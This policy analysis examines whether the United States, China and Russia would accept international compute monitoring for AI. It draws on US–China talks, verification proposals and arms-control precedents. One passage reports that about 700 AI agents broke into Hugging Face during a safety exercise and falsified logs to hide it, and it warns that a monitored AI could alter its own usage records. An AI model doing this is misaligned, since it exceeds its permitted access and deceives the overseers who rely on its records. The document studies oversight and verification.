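Chinese companies have been less reluctant to use American chips. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s, a more powerful Nvidia chip, for their data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk. The US government returned the applications without acting on them. The companies evidently thought the chips were worth the risk of depending on an American supplier, but their willingness is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would allow inside China.

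Beijing also opposed the rental rule. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported that the commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and would take countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. China was objecting to losing access to compute, and would have had reason to object even if the rule had required no monitoring.

### American control and reciprocal monitoring

The United States has not proposed compute monitoring that would apply equally to both countries, so these disputes do not show that China rejects compute monitoring in general.

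| | American tracking of exported chips | Reciprocal compute monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Chips under observation | American chips abroad | Agreed chips in both countries |
| Who receives the information | The US government | Both governments, or a shared inspectorate |
| Purpose | To keep chips from Chinese users | To check limits that both sides accept |
| Who has to trust the equipment | Mainly American officials | Both sides |
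| China's response | Opposition | Little on record |

China made a similar distinction in the test-ban talks, where it objected to evidence from American satellites but proposed satellites that all members would share. It might find a tracking device less objectionable if Chinese engineers helped design it and American chips carried it too. But China also resisted the treaty's on-site inspections, which would have applied to all members. Reciprocity would remove one of its objections to compute monitoring, but probably not all of them.

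American tracking could also make reciprocal monitoring harder to negotiate. The Trilateral Initiative struggled to design a machine that both the host and the inspectors could trust, even though the participants were cooperating. If China first encounters location tracking as a tool for denying it chips, its officials will have more reason to suspect similar devices in a later agreement. But American auditors would gain experience counting chips at foreign data centers, and engineers would learn how well location checks work against people trying to defeat them.

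### China's powers over its own developers

Chinese regulators already have the right to see some of the material that foreign inspectors would want. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, companies must cooperate with official inspections and explain on request the sources, size and types of their training data, how they labeled it and how their algorithms work. They must also provide technical help. Officials must keep state secrets, business secrets and personal information confidential.

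These powers could help China carry out an agreement, because its officials could collect usage records from private companies without the constitutional disputes over warrants that might slow inspections in the United States. But China might not share the results with Washington, and an American government would be unlikely to accept a Chinese regulator's word on whether a Chinese company had broken the rules. China's domestic inspections show only that its government is willing to let some of its own officials examine a developer's training data.

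A Chinese standards committee first published the AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024, and it is now at version 3.0. The framework mainly gives AI developers and users guidance on risks and safeguards. Like these domestic measures, it is evidence that Beijing takes AI safety seriously, but it is weak evidence about whether Beijing would accept foreign inspectors.

China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, which is almost the opposite of the American position. In July 2025 it published an action plan that supported the UN as the main channel, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a new organization for cooperation on AI. But nobody has decided what powers the UN would have, so China can easily support a UN role without committing to admit anyone to a data center.

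### Russia

Russia has said little publicly about compute monitoring. None of the points in the Shenzhen declaration concerns AI, and Russia is not part of the US–Chinese AI dialogue. It voted against UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. Those votes suggest that it is wary of new international rules on military AI, but the resolutions did not call on any country to open its data centers.

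Russia also appears to have little advanced compute. In its revised national AI strategy of February 2024, it put its supercomputing capacity for AI at 0.073 exaflops in 2022 and set a target of at least one exaflop by 2030. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second, the full speed of 1,000 H100-class chips. Supercomputer rankings usually measure more precise arithmetic, which AI chips perform more slowly. If the strategy uses that measure, the target is closer to 15,000 chips. Either number is far below the 100,000 chips in a single large cluster. The 2022 figure is old and may leave out some private or military systems, but American export controls have made it hard for Russia to catch up.

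An agreement between the United States and China could therefore cover most of the relevant chips without Russia. It would still need rules on renting chips, because a Russian developer could use a data center in another country.

### The US–Chinese AI dialogue

The most direct contact between the two leading AI powers began at a White House summit in late September 2026, where Trump and Xi agreed to continue talks on advanced AI and to create a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's foreign ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said it would cover the technology's risks and benefits.

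Recent accidents had made the need for a channel more obvious. VOA cites a case in which nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese hospital or power company, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack. Falsified logs are also a risk for compute monitoring, because usage records would be unreliable if the AI system under examination could change them.

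A warning channel needs less trust than an inspection because each government decides what to report. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. As of November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after a warning.

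Bessent gave the fullest American account of the agenda in a speech on November 10. The Treasury's prepared text, summarized in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), named three subjects: how to evaluate and test advanced models before release, how to keep human judgment in command, and the incident channel. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices" on the first two. But he also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement did not include Bessent's list.

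Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rental rule took effect. Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", in the words of Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters. He did not say what the guardrails would be.

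Bessent was more specific. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese account quoted in the article mentions only human control in general. Even if both sides understood the commitment as Bessent described it, compute monitoring could do little to verify it, because a chip count, or even a full record of a training run, would not show whether an officer had approved a strike.

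It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, and published accounts of the meeting describe the presidents' conversation but no session between AI officials. Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have counted the leaders' exchange as the November round. Alternatively, officials may have met privately. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

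The published agenda includes neither monitoring nor inspection. A country sending an incident warning would choose what to disclose, and the two countries could exchange testing methods without saying how many chips they have. Discussions about testing could eventually be useful, because inspectors would need an agreed way to recognize a dangerous model before they could verify a ban on one. So far, though, Bessent has only said that he expects such an exchange.

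## What do published assessments say about acceptance?

None of the three governments has proposed compute monitoring that would apply to its own data centers, but researchers have designed it in some detail. Most of them study whether inspectors could catch a violation, and far fewer consider whether Washington and Beijing would let the inspectors in. Those who do usually assume an answer without arguing for it.

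### From a nuclear comparison to a draft treaty

Early authors looked for verification methods. Baker, in a 2023 study of nuclear verification, was cautiously hopeful, provided that researchers first found secure ways to inspect chips. A year later, Wasil, Reed and colleagues surveyed ten methods, from satellite images to inspections of data centers and chip factories. Later authors have worked out the engineering and drafted rules for governments to sign.

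*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford University report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examined five types of agreement, ranging from shared knowledge of AI risks to limits on AI-enabled weapons. Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and described six ways to check large-scale AI work. Their paper had not yet gone through formal peer review.

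The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, wants to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) until someone can make it safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart (2024), reviews possible verification methods and estimates how ready each one is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight such works and asked which would fail first. Daley published an argument about politics in August.

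| Assessment | Assumption about governments | Conclusion | Deepest access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | They make a serious effort for about five years | They could then verify rules on data center computing, which they cannot do today | Workloads, examined by machines in a shared data center |
| Baker and colleagues | A severe shared danger could bring rivals together | Six methods could work, but the three technical ones need much more research | Workloads, examined by secure devices |
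| Scher and Thiergart | "Substantial political will" | Verification is feasible even soon, if inspectors get more access | Workloads, partly rerun in a trusted data center |
| Scher and colleagues | The will does not exist yet, but could if leaders understood the danger | The draft treaty would have worked technically in 2025 | Workloads, with inspectors on site |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Left out of the analysis | Hidden chips would defeat the rules first | Workloads, partly rerun |
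| Daley | Both sides want warning of large training runs | Better monitoring can make agreement harder | Usage records, plus managed access if something looks wrong |

### Possible, but how soon and with how much access?

Harack and colleagues deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that developers could train large models across many small sites, that algorithms might improve quickly, that armies and spies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might cover even that work. Their solution combines special monitoring hardware in each data center with a separate data center that both sides have checked. They were less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, where they expected verification to remain limited even after five years.

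These assumptions make the technical conclusion more convincing, but the five years of effort would also require political support. Governments would have to pay for the equipment and let engineers install it before knowing whether it would lead to a treaty. The wide spread of expert estimates in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief suggests that the timetable is also uncertain.

Baker and colleagues hope to avoid depending on any one device. Their six methods are security features in the chips, taps on the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each method independently had a 40 percent chance of exposing a violation, all six together would have about a 95 percent chance. If a state could defeat the first three, which are technical, the other three would still have about a 78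 percent chance. In practice the methods would be less independent than this, because a government able to frighten one potential whistleblower could probably also frighten the people inspectors interview.

Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors can often make up for missing technology if they get more physical access. Chips that securely report their own location might take years to develop, but inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Scher and Thiergart find this encouraging, but an agreement that governments needed in a hurry would require the most intrusive inspections, which would make it harder for them to accept.

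One of their proposals avoids this problem. An operator could divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still run models to answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine and monitor the connections rather than the workloads, without seeing any code.

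Waiting for better technology could also make dangerous projects harder to find. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years, with the same type of chip and the same training time. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that outsiders could find a site that small, so some dangerous projects could become undetectable during the five years that Harack's team would spend preparing. The decline may not continue at the same rate, and it would matter less for an agreement that covers only the very largest models.

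Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden chips are the weakest point in monitoring. New chips come from a few factories, and inspectors can watch known data centers or, in the worst case, have them shut down. If inspectors cannot find the hidden chips, they will monitor "only the compute that actors choose to show".

This order of failure covers only technical limits. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections may stop monitoring first. They also do not address how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. That is a large omission, since seven of the eight works they compare call for on-site inspectors and six for challenge inspections.

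### What MIRI's treaty would ask of Washington and Beijing

The draft by Scher and colleagues would require every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Such a group cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to small companies and university laboratories. Both countries would monitor the facilities continuously.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector had both approved it in writing at the site. They could see the training code and data under supervision but could not take any away. A new international body could also request copies of the model. These runs could use only approved methods and would be small by the standards of the leading companies, which would limit what the developer lost. The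 access would still be far greater than either country has ever given the other.

Some of the provisions would also increase the host's fear of attack. The draft concentrates chips at known sites partly so that other countries can disable them if the owner breaks the agreement. It also allows for equipment that could switch chips off remotely, a possibility China's internet regulator raised when it asked Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. The orders would come from a council whose first members would be the United States and China. The council would act by consensus, so neither could lawfully use the switch alone, but both would worry about someone using it unlawfully.

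Scher and colleagues make concessions to secrecy. At sites important to national security, foreign inspectors might get less physical access, and instruments would do more of the monitoring. That would make the treaty easier to sign, but a government planning to cheat would probably cheat at such a site. The council would also have to approve challenge inspections. Read on its own, the consensus rule would let either country block an inspection of its own territory, which the Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow.

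The authors write that "there is not yet political will" for the treaty, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building. But they also believe that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough. They offer little evidence for this prediction about leaders.

Baker and colleagues cite the cooperation that followed the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001, as precedents. The missile crisis is a mixed precedent because the partial test ban that followed it avoided the need for inspectors. A scare can make governments want an agreement without making them more willing to open secret sites.

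### Daley's feedback loop

Daley starts from a much smaller bargain, in which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a certain size in advance, but neither would have to limit its AI. Companies would keep records that are hard to alter without detection. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask for managed access if they did not match. Each country would get a warning before the other finished a major new model.

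Even this needs favorable conditions. Both countries have to expect AI development to continue, neither can expect a small lead to become permanent, and the cost of an emergency effort to catch up has to outweigh the benefits of secrecy. Daley assumes all this and says so. He then argues that the usual problems of verification would feed each other:

1. A government fears that monitoring will help foreign spies, so it limits what the monitors can see.
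2. The limits leave its rival less certain that it is complying.
3. Politicians, generals or intelligence officials on the rival's side use the doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more access, which brings back the fear of spies.

The first two steps follow from Coe and Vaynman's trade-off and the third from Gallagher's history of the test ban. Daley adds that AI would speed up the whole cycle. The same software that detects a prohibited training run could extract secrets from harmless-looking records. A series of reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments and, combined with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity data, when its next model is due. A rival could also store the records and analyze them later with better AI, so the host has to worry about what they might reveal in ten years. Better monitoring equipment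 could therefore make agreement harder.

Whether it does depends on how much it improves detection compared with how much more information it leaks. Suppose a state values an agreement at 10 and its rival insists on a 30 percent chance of detecting a violation. At first, the chance of detection equals the share of full access that the state grants, and the harm to the state from leaked information, on the same scale as the agreement's value, is 25 times that share.

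| Situation | Access needed | Cost of leakage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 7.5 | Deal |
| Better analysis doubles detection and triples leakage | 0.15 | 11.25 | No deal |
| Better analysis doubles detection, and safeguards stop leakage from rising | 0.15 | 3.75 | Deal |
| The same safeguards, but the rival now insists on a 90 percent chance | 0.45 | 11.25 | No deal |

Daley gives good reasons to fear the second situation but no measurements showing it is the likely one. Measurements might not help much, because the host cannot see how good its rival's analysts are. It will probably assume they are very good and decide on that basis.

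Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that the parties can separate the answer to the compliance question from all other information, and the host can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. This goes further than an information barrier, which controls what one machine displays. Daley also wants tests of what an analyst could learn by asking many questions or by combining the answers with other data. He cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it conjecture that anything similar would work against a determined state.

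He would also have independent teams test claims about cheating under agreed conditions, so that opponents could not present every imaginable trick as proof that verification is hopeless. He expects these measures only to slow the cycle.

### Can cryptography stop the leak?

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic. Cryptographers have developed ways for one party to run agreed code on its private data and give another party a trustworthy result without revealing the data. Unlike a human inspector, who may remember everything in the room, a program can be written to keep nothing, and both sides can read it in advance to check.

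Harack thinks the confidential computing features in the newest AI chips are probably good enough for commercial models. He does not trust them with state secrets, because the companies that designed them were not trying to keep out great powers. For those secrets he suggests a stronger arrangement:

1. As a developer's chips work, special hardware produces a cryptographic fingerprint of the data and computations, which reveals nothing about them.
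2. The developer later brings the data to a neutral data center that both countries oversee.
3. The center checks the data against the fingerprints to make sure the developer has not substituted anything.
4. It runs the other side's tests and releases only the results.

The tests can stay secret as well. A test of whether a model knows how to make biological weapons might contain dangerous information, and a developer who saw the questions could train the model to pass.

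If this worked, it would considerably weaken the first step of Daley's cycle, because a country could prove what it had trained without handing over the model. But a rival might still learn something from how often the developer visited the center and how much data it brought. The fingerprints would also cover only computing on monitored hardware, not on hidden chips. And both countries would have to trust the devices that made the fingerprints, a problem the Trilateral Initiative never fully solved for plutonium.

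Cryptography helps least with the third step. Daley notes that a protocol can limit what it reveals but can't determine how much remaining risk Washington or Beijing should accept. A senator who wants to block a treaty could cite the novelty of the mathematics, just as Reagan's officials cited the limits of seismology.

### Skeptics in Washington

Some American critics think these proposals are wrong to use arms control as a model. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that arms control's practice of counting and capping weapons does not suit it. In its view, the real contest is over chips, factories, talent and energy. Inspectors can count chips, so the objection is stronger on governments' willingness to accept limits than on the technique of verifying them. A government would find it much harder to cap something its whole economy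 depends on than to give up a class of missile.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the AI security company Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms control negotiators and concluded that the United States and China will not sign an AI treaty if things continue as they are. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to approve it. He expects a deadly AI accident to bring Trump and Xi together instead, but warns that the United States does not yet have the technology to be confident that China had stopped.

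The Senate is a real obstacle, and it rejected the test ban in 1999, but it did approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows challenge inspections. The second warning matters more, because if the accident came first, the presidents would face the problem Scher and Thiergart describe and would have to use inspectors where they lacked instruments.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, but they want the US government to speed up work on verification for "mutually distrustful parties" so that slowing down is an option. They also want it to extend the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. These aims may conflict. A larger lead might make China more interested in an agreement, but by Daley's reasoning it would also make the United States less interested.

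### Few Chinese voices

Chinese experts are largely missing from the main technical assessments. The Oxford report, the six-method study and the two MIRI works list no authors affiliated with Chinese institutions. Wu Riqiang's suggestion that Beijing may be growing more confident about risk reduction was about nuclear weapons, not AI. Most of the claims in these works about what China would accept therefore come from people outside China, who may be wrong about which secrets Beijing considers most important.

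The experience of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei offers a little evidence about inspecting software. IPG-Journal's German article *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* ("No will, no control") reports that Huawei agreed in 2018 to a technical review by British security agencies. The company also set up a center in Brussels where outsiders could examine its source code. Many European countries still rejected its 5G equipment, for what the article calls political reasons.

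The article uses this to argue that mistrust is a bigger obstacle than technique. The governments may also have had a technical reason, since a review of today's code cannot guarantee what a later update will contain. A Chinese company was willing to show foreigners its code when it had a large market to win, but a government would be protecting its own secrets rather than selling a product.

### Judgments on the US–Chinese dialogue

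War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats the new dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental escalation. They are not arms control, because they include no verification or enforcement and would not limit either country's AI. This fairly describes what the two governments have announced. But confidence-building measures can include inspections. The 1986 Stockholm document, which had a similar purpose, let foreign officers inspect military exercises at short notice.

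The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk conversation with the former US arms control officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, presents that agreement as only a starting point. Neither side can check the other's compliance with it by counting or monitoring chips.

### Where the assessments agree

Even authors who disagree about slowing AI down want governments to fund verification research before they need the results. The technical authors also agree that chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. They agree that existing equipment cannot verify a limit on training while protecting a great power's secrets, and differ mainly over how long better equipment would take to develop and how much inspectors could do in the meantime.

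A treaty would need devices that American and Chinese engineers had each tried to break. The British pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined had no such requirement, and nobody has yet tested the equipment this way, though Baker et al. and Daley both recommend it. The testing could begin without a treaty, on an ordinary commercial model. Each team could then tell its own government how much it had learned about the other side, which would give officials some evidence of how much they might reveal by accepting verification.

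## What does the historical record predict about compute monitoring?

The best guide to what the United States, China and Russia might accept is what they have accepted before, at least until American and Chinese engineers have tested monitoring equipment together. Past cases support a fairly firm prediction about which kinds of access a state would grant first, but a much weaker one about whether or when it would grant any. The marks in the tables and the predictions below are inferences from those cases, not findings from a published study.

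### Eleven decisions about access

On each of these occasions, at least one of the three powers had to decide whether to admit foreign inspectors or instruments. "Secrets at risk" means the risk to secrets that remained under protective rules such as managed access. "Own means" are national technical means, such as satellites. The last column shows whether a state whose answer was in doubt changed leaders during the talks.

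| Case | Access | Countable object? | Secrets at risk | Assurance from own means | Near parity? | New leader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban talks, 1958–63 | Refused | No | High | Some | No | No |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | Refused | Yes | High | Some | No | No |
| Stockholm document, 1986 | Accepted | Yes | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Accepted | Yes | Moderate | Some | Yes | Yes |
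| START I, 1991 | Accepted | Yes | Moderate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Accepted, with managed access | No | Moderate | Little | No | Yes |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 (China) | Accepted, but not in force | No | Moderate | Some | No | No |
| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 (US) | Refused | No | High | Little | No | Yes |
| Trilateral Initiative, 2002 | Dropped | Yes | Low | Little | Yes | Yes |
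| New START, 2010 | Accepted | Yes | Moderate | Yes | Yes | No |
| New START inspections, 2022 (Russia) | Refused | Yes | Moderate | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the conditions are only slightly more common among the accepted cases.

| Condition | Six accepted cases | Five refused or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors could count the object | 4 | 3 |
| Secrets at risk were low or moderate | 6 | 2 |
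| Own means gave at least some assurance | 5 | 3 |
| The parties were near parity | 4 | 2 |
| A new leader had taken over | 4 | 2 |

The risk to secrets separates the two groups best, but it is also the most subjective factor, because officials who refuse inspectors usually say they are protecting secrets. Some evidence that this risk mattered, however, predates the refusals or comes from a different setting. Coe and Vaynman cite a secret 1963 US assessment that Moscow mainly feared inspectors would find new targets for American missiles. In 1959, the Soviet Union had also accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect.

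The first four conditions are more informative together than separately. All four were present in five cases, and states accepted inspectors in four of those. The exception is Russia's refusal in 2022, when it was at war with a country the United States was arming. States accepted inspections in two of the other six cases, the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties, which were both agreements among many countries. No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, and the test-ban treaty has not entered into force.

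A new leader can also end cooperation. Gorbachev accepted inspectors, but the George W. Bush administration rejected the biological weapons protocol, and both Bush and Putin lost interest in the Trilateral Initiative.

### Evidence from larger datasets

At the Uppsala workshop in April 2026, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the depth of access and whether the host could refuse an inspection (*Trust but Quantify*, 2026). START I scored 59, New START 57 and the INF Treaty 54, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on less dangerous ones, with many exceptions. The team attributes the highest scores to "political symmetry", meaning that both sides had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks.

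This supports the mark for parity, but the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had the fourth-highest score, 49, even though Iran was far weaker than the United States and did not get to inspect American plants in return. The scores are also based on what a treaty says rather than what happens under it, so New START scored 57 even though there were no inspections under it in its last six years.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START. The low rate since 2000 is discouraging, although it partly reflects how many weapons the treaties of the 1990s already covered.

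### What each power might accept at commercial clusters

Counting chips at a large commercial cluster meets three of the four conditions. Inspectors can count the chips, managed access can protect most secrets, and satellites already reveal the building. It does not meet the fourth condition, parity, because the United States has more advanced compute than China and its export rules are meant to keep it ahead.

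A cap on chips would therefore resemble the missile freeze proposed in 1964, which Moscow opposed partly because it would have left the Soviet Union with fewer missiles than the United States. China could raise the same objection to a cap that preserved an American lead. An agreement like Daley's, in which each side warns the other of large training runs but accepts no limits, would largely avoid this problem.

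In the next table, "likely" means that the state has accepted something similar and still does. "Possible" means that it has accepted something similar only within tight limits, or once accepted it but no longer does. "Unlikely" means that it has never accepted anything similar. The ratings apply only if the government wants an agreement and its rivals accept the same terms.

| Level of access | United States | China | Russia |
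|---|---|---|---|
| Remote observation | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Declared inventories | Likely | Possible | Possible |
| Counting visits | Likely at listed sites | Possible, with international inspectors | Possible after the war in Ukraine |
| Usage records | Possible | Possible, with jointly built equipment | Possible after the war in Ukraine |
| Examination of workloads | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

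The United States has admitted foreign inspectors to missile bases and chemical plants. Congress would probably attach conditions to compute inspections like those it wrote for chemical inspections, including warrants, escorts and a presidential right of refusal. China might copy the right of refusal, and either country could then block inspections.

It is hard to predict whether China would agree to declare its inventories of compute. It declares more than a thousand chemical plants every year, but it stopped reporting its civilian plutonium after 2016, and compute may now seem to Beijing more like plutonium than like industrial chemicals. For visits to count chips, the choice of inspectors could matter as much as the rules. Nearly all two-party treaties have the parties inspect each other, whereas China has long experience with inspectors from international organizations. International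 bodies are also the usual choice when one state accuses another. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that these bodies ran 9 of 13 challenge mechanisms, but only 21 percent of all the mechanisms in the data.

Russia gave the United States data and access under New START until the pandemic and the war, so it does not object to providing them in all circumstances. It has so few AI chips that its participation would matter less than that of countries with many. An inventory might still embarrass Russia by confirming how far behind it is. Khrushchev had a similar but more serious worry that inspections would reveal how few missiles the Soviet Union had.

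The missile-test data that Washington and Moscow shared under START I are a partial precedent for sharing usage records. China has accepted test-ban monitoring stations on its territory. In both cases the instruments recorded physical events, and neither treaty let a foreign government study the host's software. Inspecting workloads would be most like inspecting a warhead's design, which no treaty has allowed. The three governments might accept an information barrier instead, but the Trilateral Initiative never got one adopted.

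Washington and Beijing would also have different things to lose from monitoring. In 1951 the CIA assessed which side would learn more if the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other, according to Coe and Vaynman. It expected Americans to gain more general information, because Soviet society was so closed, but thought that the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research. A similar split is plausible for AI. Outsiders know less about Chinese data centers than American ones, so Washington would probably learn more than Beijing from inventories and visits. For the United States, disclosing usage records and workloads would be the greater danger as long as its laboratories lead. Each government may therefore prefer the kind of monitoring that hurts its rival more.

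Public offers are a poor guide to these preferences. Coe and Vaynman note that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe at home, because it was confident the Soviet Union would refuse. The same may be true of China's current support for biological inspections.

### Military and intelligence clusters

States usually write exclusions for their most secret sites into inspection agreements. The United States and China can both keep IAEA inspectors away from sensitive sites, and the Iran agreement left out military bases. The INF Treaty and New START opened military bases to inspectors only because they limited the missiles there.

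An agreement on commercial AI would therefore probably exclude clusters at weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies in the United States, Russia and China. Remote observation would continue, since no government can prevent it. An agreement that limited military AI itself could include declarations and visits to count hardware. The United States and Russia, which have opened missile bases to each other, are more likely to accept these measures than China, which has never admitted inspectors to its nuclear arsenal. All three are unlikely to let inspectors examine usage records or workloads at these sites.

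A state could exploit exclusions by moving a prohibited training run into an excluded building or declaring a commercial cluster to be military. The parties could cap the size of excluded clusters, but outsiders might be unable to check the cap. At 40 percent of full speed, a cluster of 1,000 H100-class chips would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, which might be slow enough to tolerate. However, a cluster of 10,000 chips could finish the same run in 29 days, and a site that size would be at the limit of what satellite analysts can reliably find.

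### How reliable is the record?

Analogies improve forecasts modestly. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, asked experts to predict decisions in eight conflicts. Experts using their own judgment were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. When experts listed similar past cases and an administrator derived the forecast from them, 46 percent of the forecasts were right. The figure rose to 60 percent for experts who could name at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Nobody has direct experience of inspecting a rival's AI, and results from eight varied conflicts may not apply to arms control. They are still a good reason to place only modest confidence in forecasts that an outcome is "likely" or "unlikely".

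The eleven cases are also not all independent. Gorbachev's government signed three of the four agreements that met all the conditions, and the fourth largely renewed the third. These four could reasonably count as one change of policy followed by a renewal. In that case, a single leader accounts for most of the apparent effect of parity, because the two countries had been near parity since the 1970s without admitting inspectors.

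The record also omits negotiations that never started. If governments avoid talks they expect to fail, this omission makes access look more common than it is. But some agreements that nobody proposed might have succeeded, and leaving those out has the opposite effect. The few cases cannot show which error is larger.

### Why the record may be too pessimistic

A forecaster in 1984 who had only the first two cases, both refusals, would sensibly have predicted that Moscow would keep refusing, and would have been wrong within two years. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, according to Coe and Vaynman, Marshal Akhromeyev argued that inspectors would discover how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions in Europe were and "see all that shame". The politicians outvoted him, and he left to discuss inspections with the Americans. By 1987 a Soviet negotiator was complaining that the United States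 wanted inspectors only at the gates of missile factories, while his government would let them inside. Some of these offers were probably bluffs, but Moscow would not have risked making them three years earlier.

The Americans had monitoring equipment to offer when the politics changed. In late 1983, after the missile talks collapsed, the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories for ways to monitor a factory's exits. Sandia later built a full-scale demonstration site, and American engineers devised the X-ray system that inspectors later used at Votkinsk. This precedent is probably the best historical argument for working on AI monitoring now, while governments show little interest in using it.

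Rivals may be able to agree on strict monitoring without a reformer in power or much trust. Vaynman (2026) argues that political upheaval helps because it makes a state less sure of its rival's intentions. A government that is certain its rival will cheat won't sign an agreement. If a change of leader or public unrest makes it less certain, an agreement with strict monitoring may be worth the risk. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity after the Iran–Contra scandal, in which US officials secretly sold arms to Iran.

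Wan, Tefera and colleagues instead think that verification requires "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". Both sides had doubts in 1987, which fits Vaynman's account better, though the Bush administration's decisions in 2001 and 2002 show that a change of leader does not guarantee verification. If Vaynman is right, the next president in Washington or leader in Beijing could create an opportunity for it, even if they seem hostile.

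Vaynman's argument also implies that light monitoring may not be the easiest first step, because rivals who expect cheating would demand strict checks or sign nothing. Wan, Miars and colleagues instead expect AI monitoring to start with reporting and agreed triggers for follow-up, with little access to systems or training data. They are probably right about what states would tolerate, but Vaynman's argument suggests that such a light agreement might not persuade either side to give anything up.

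### Why the record may be too optimistic

Every accepted case in the table concerned a weapon that both sides expected to remain important for years, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could expect a lead in missiles to bring permanent victory. If the United States or China comes to believe that a lead in AI would be decisive, it will have much more to gain by refusing than either superpower had in 1987. That belief could prevent an agreement even if it were wrong. Daley therefore thinks that people negotiating over AI can learn about methods of verification from arms control, but that its strategic logic may not apply to AI.

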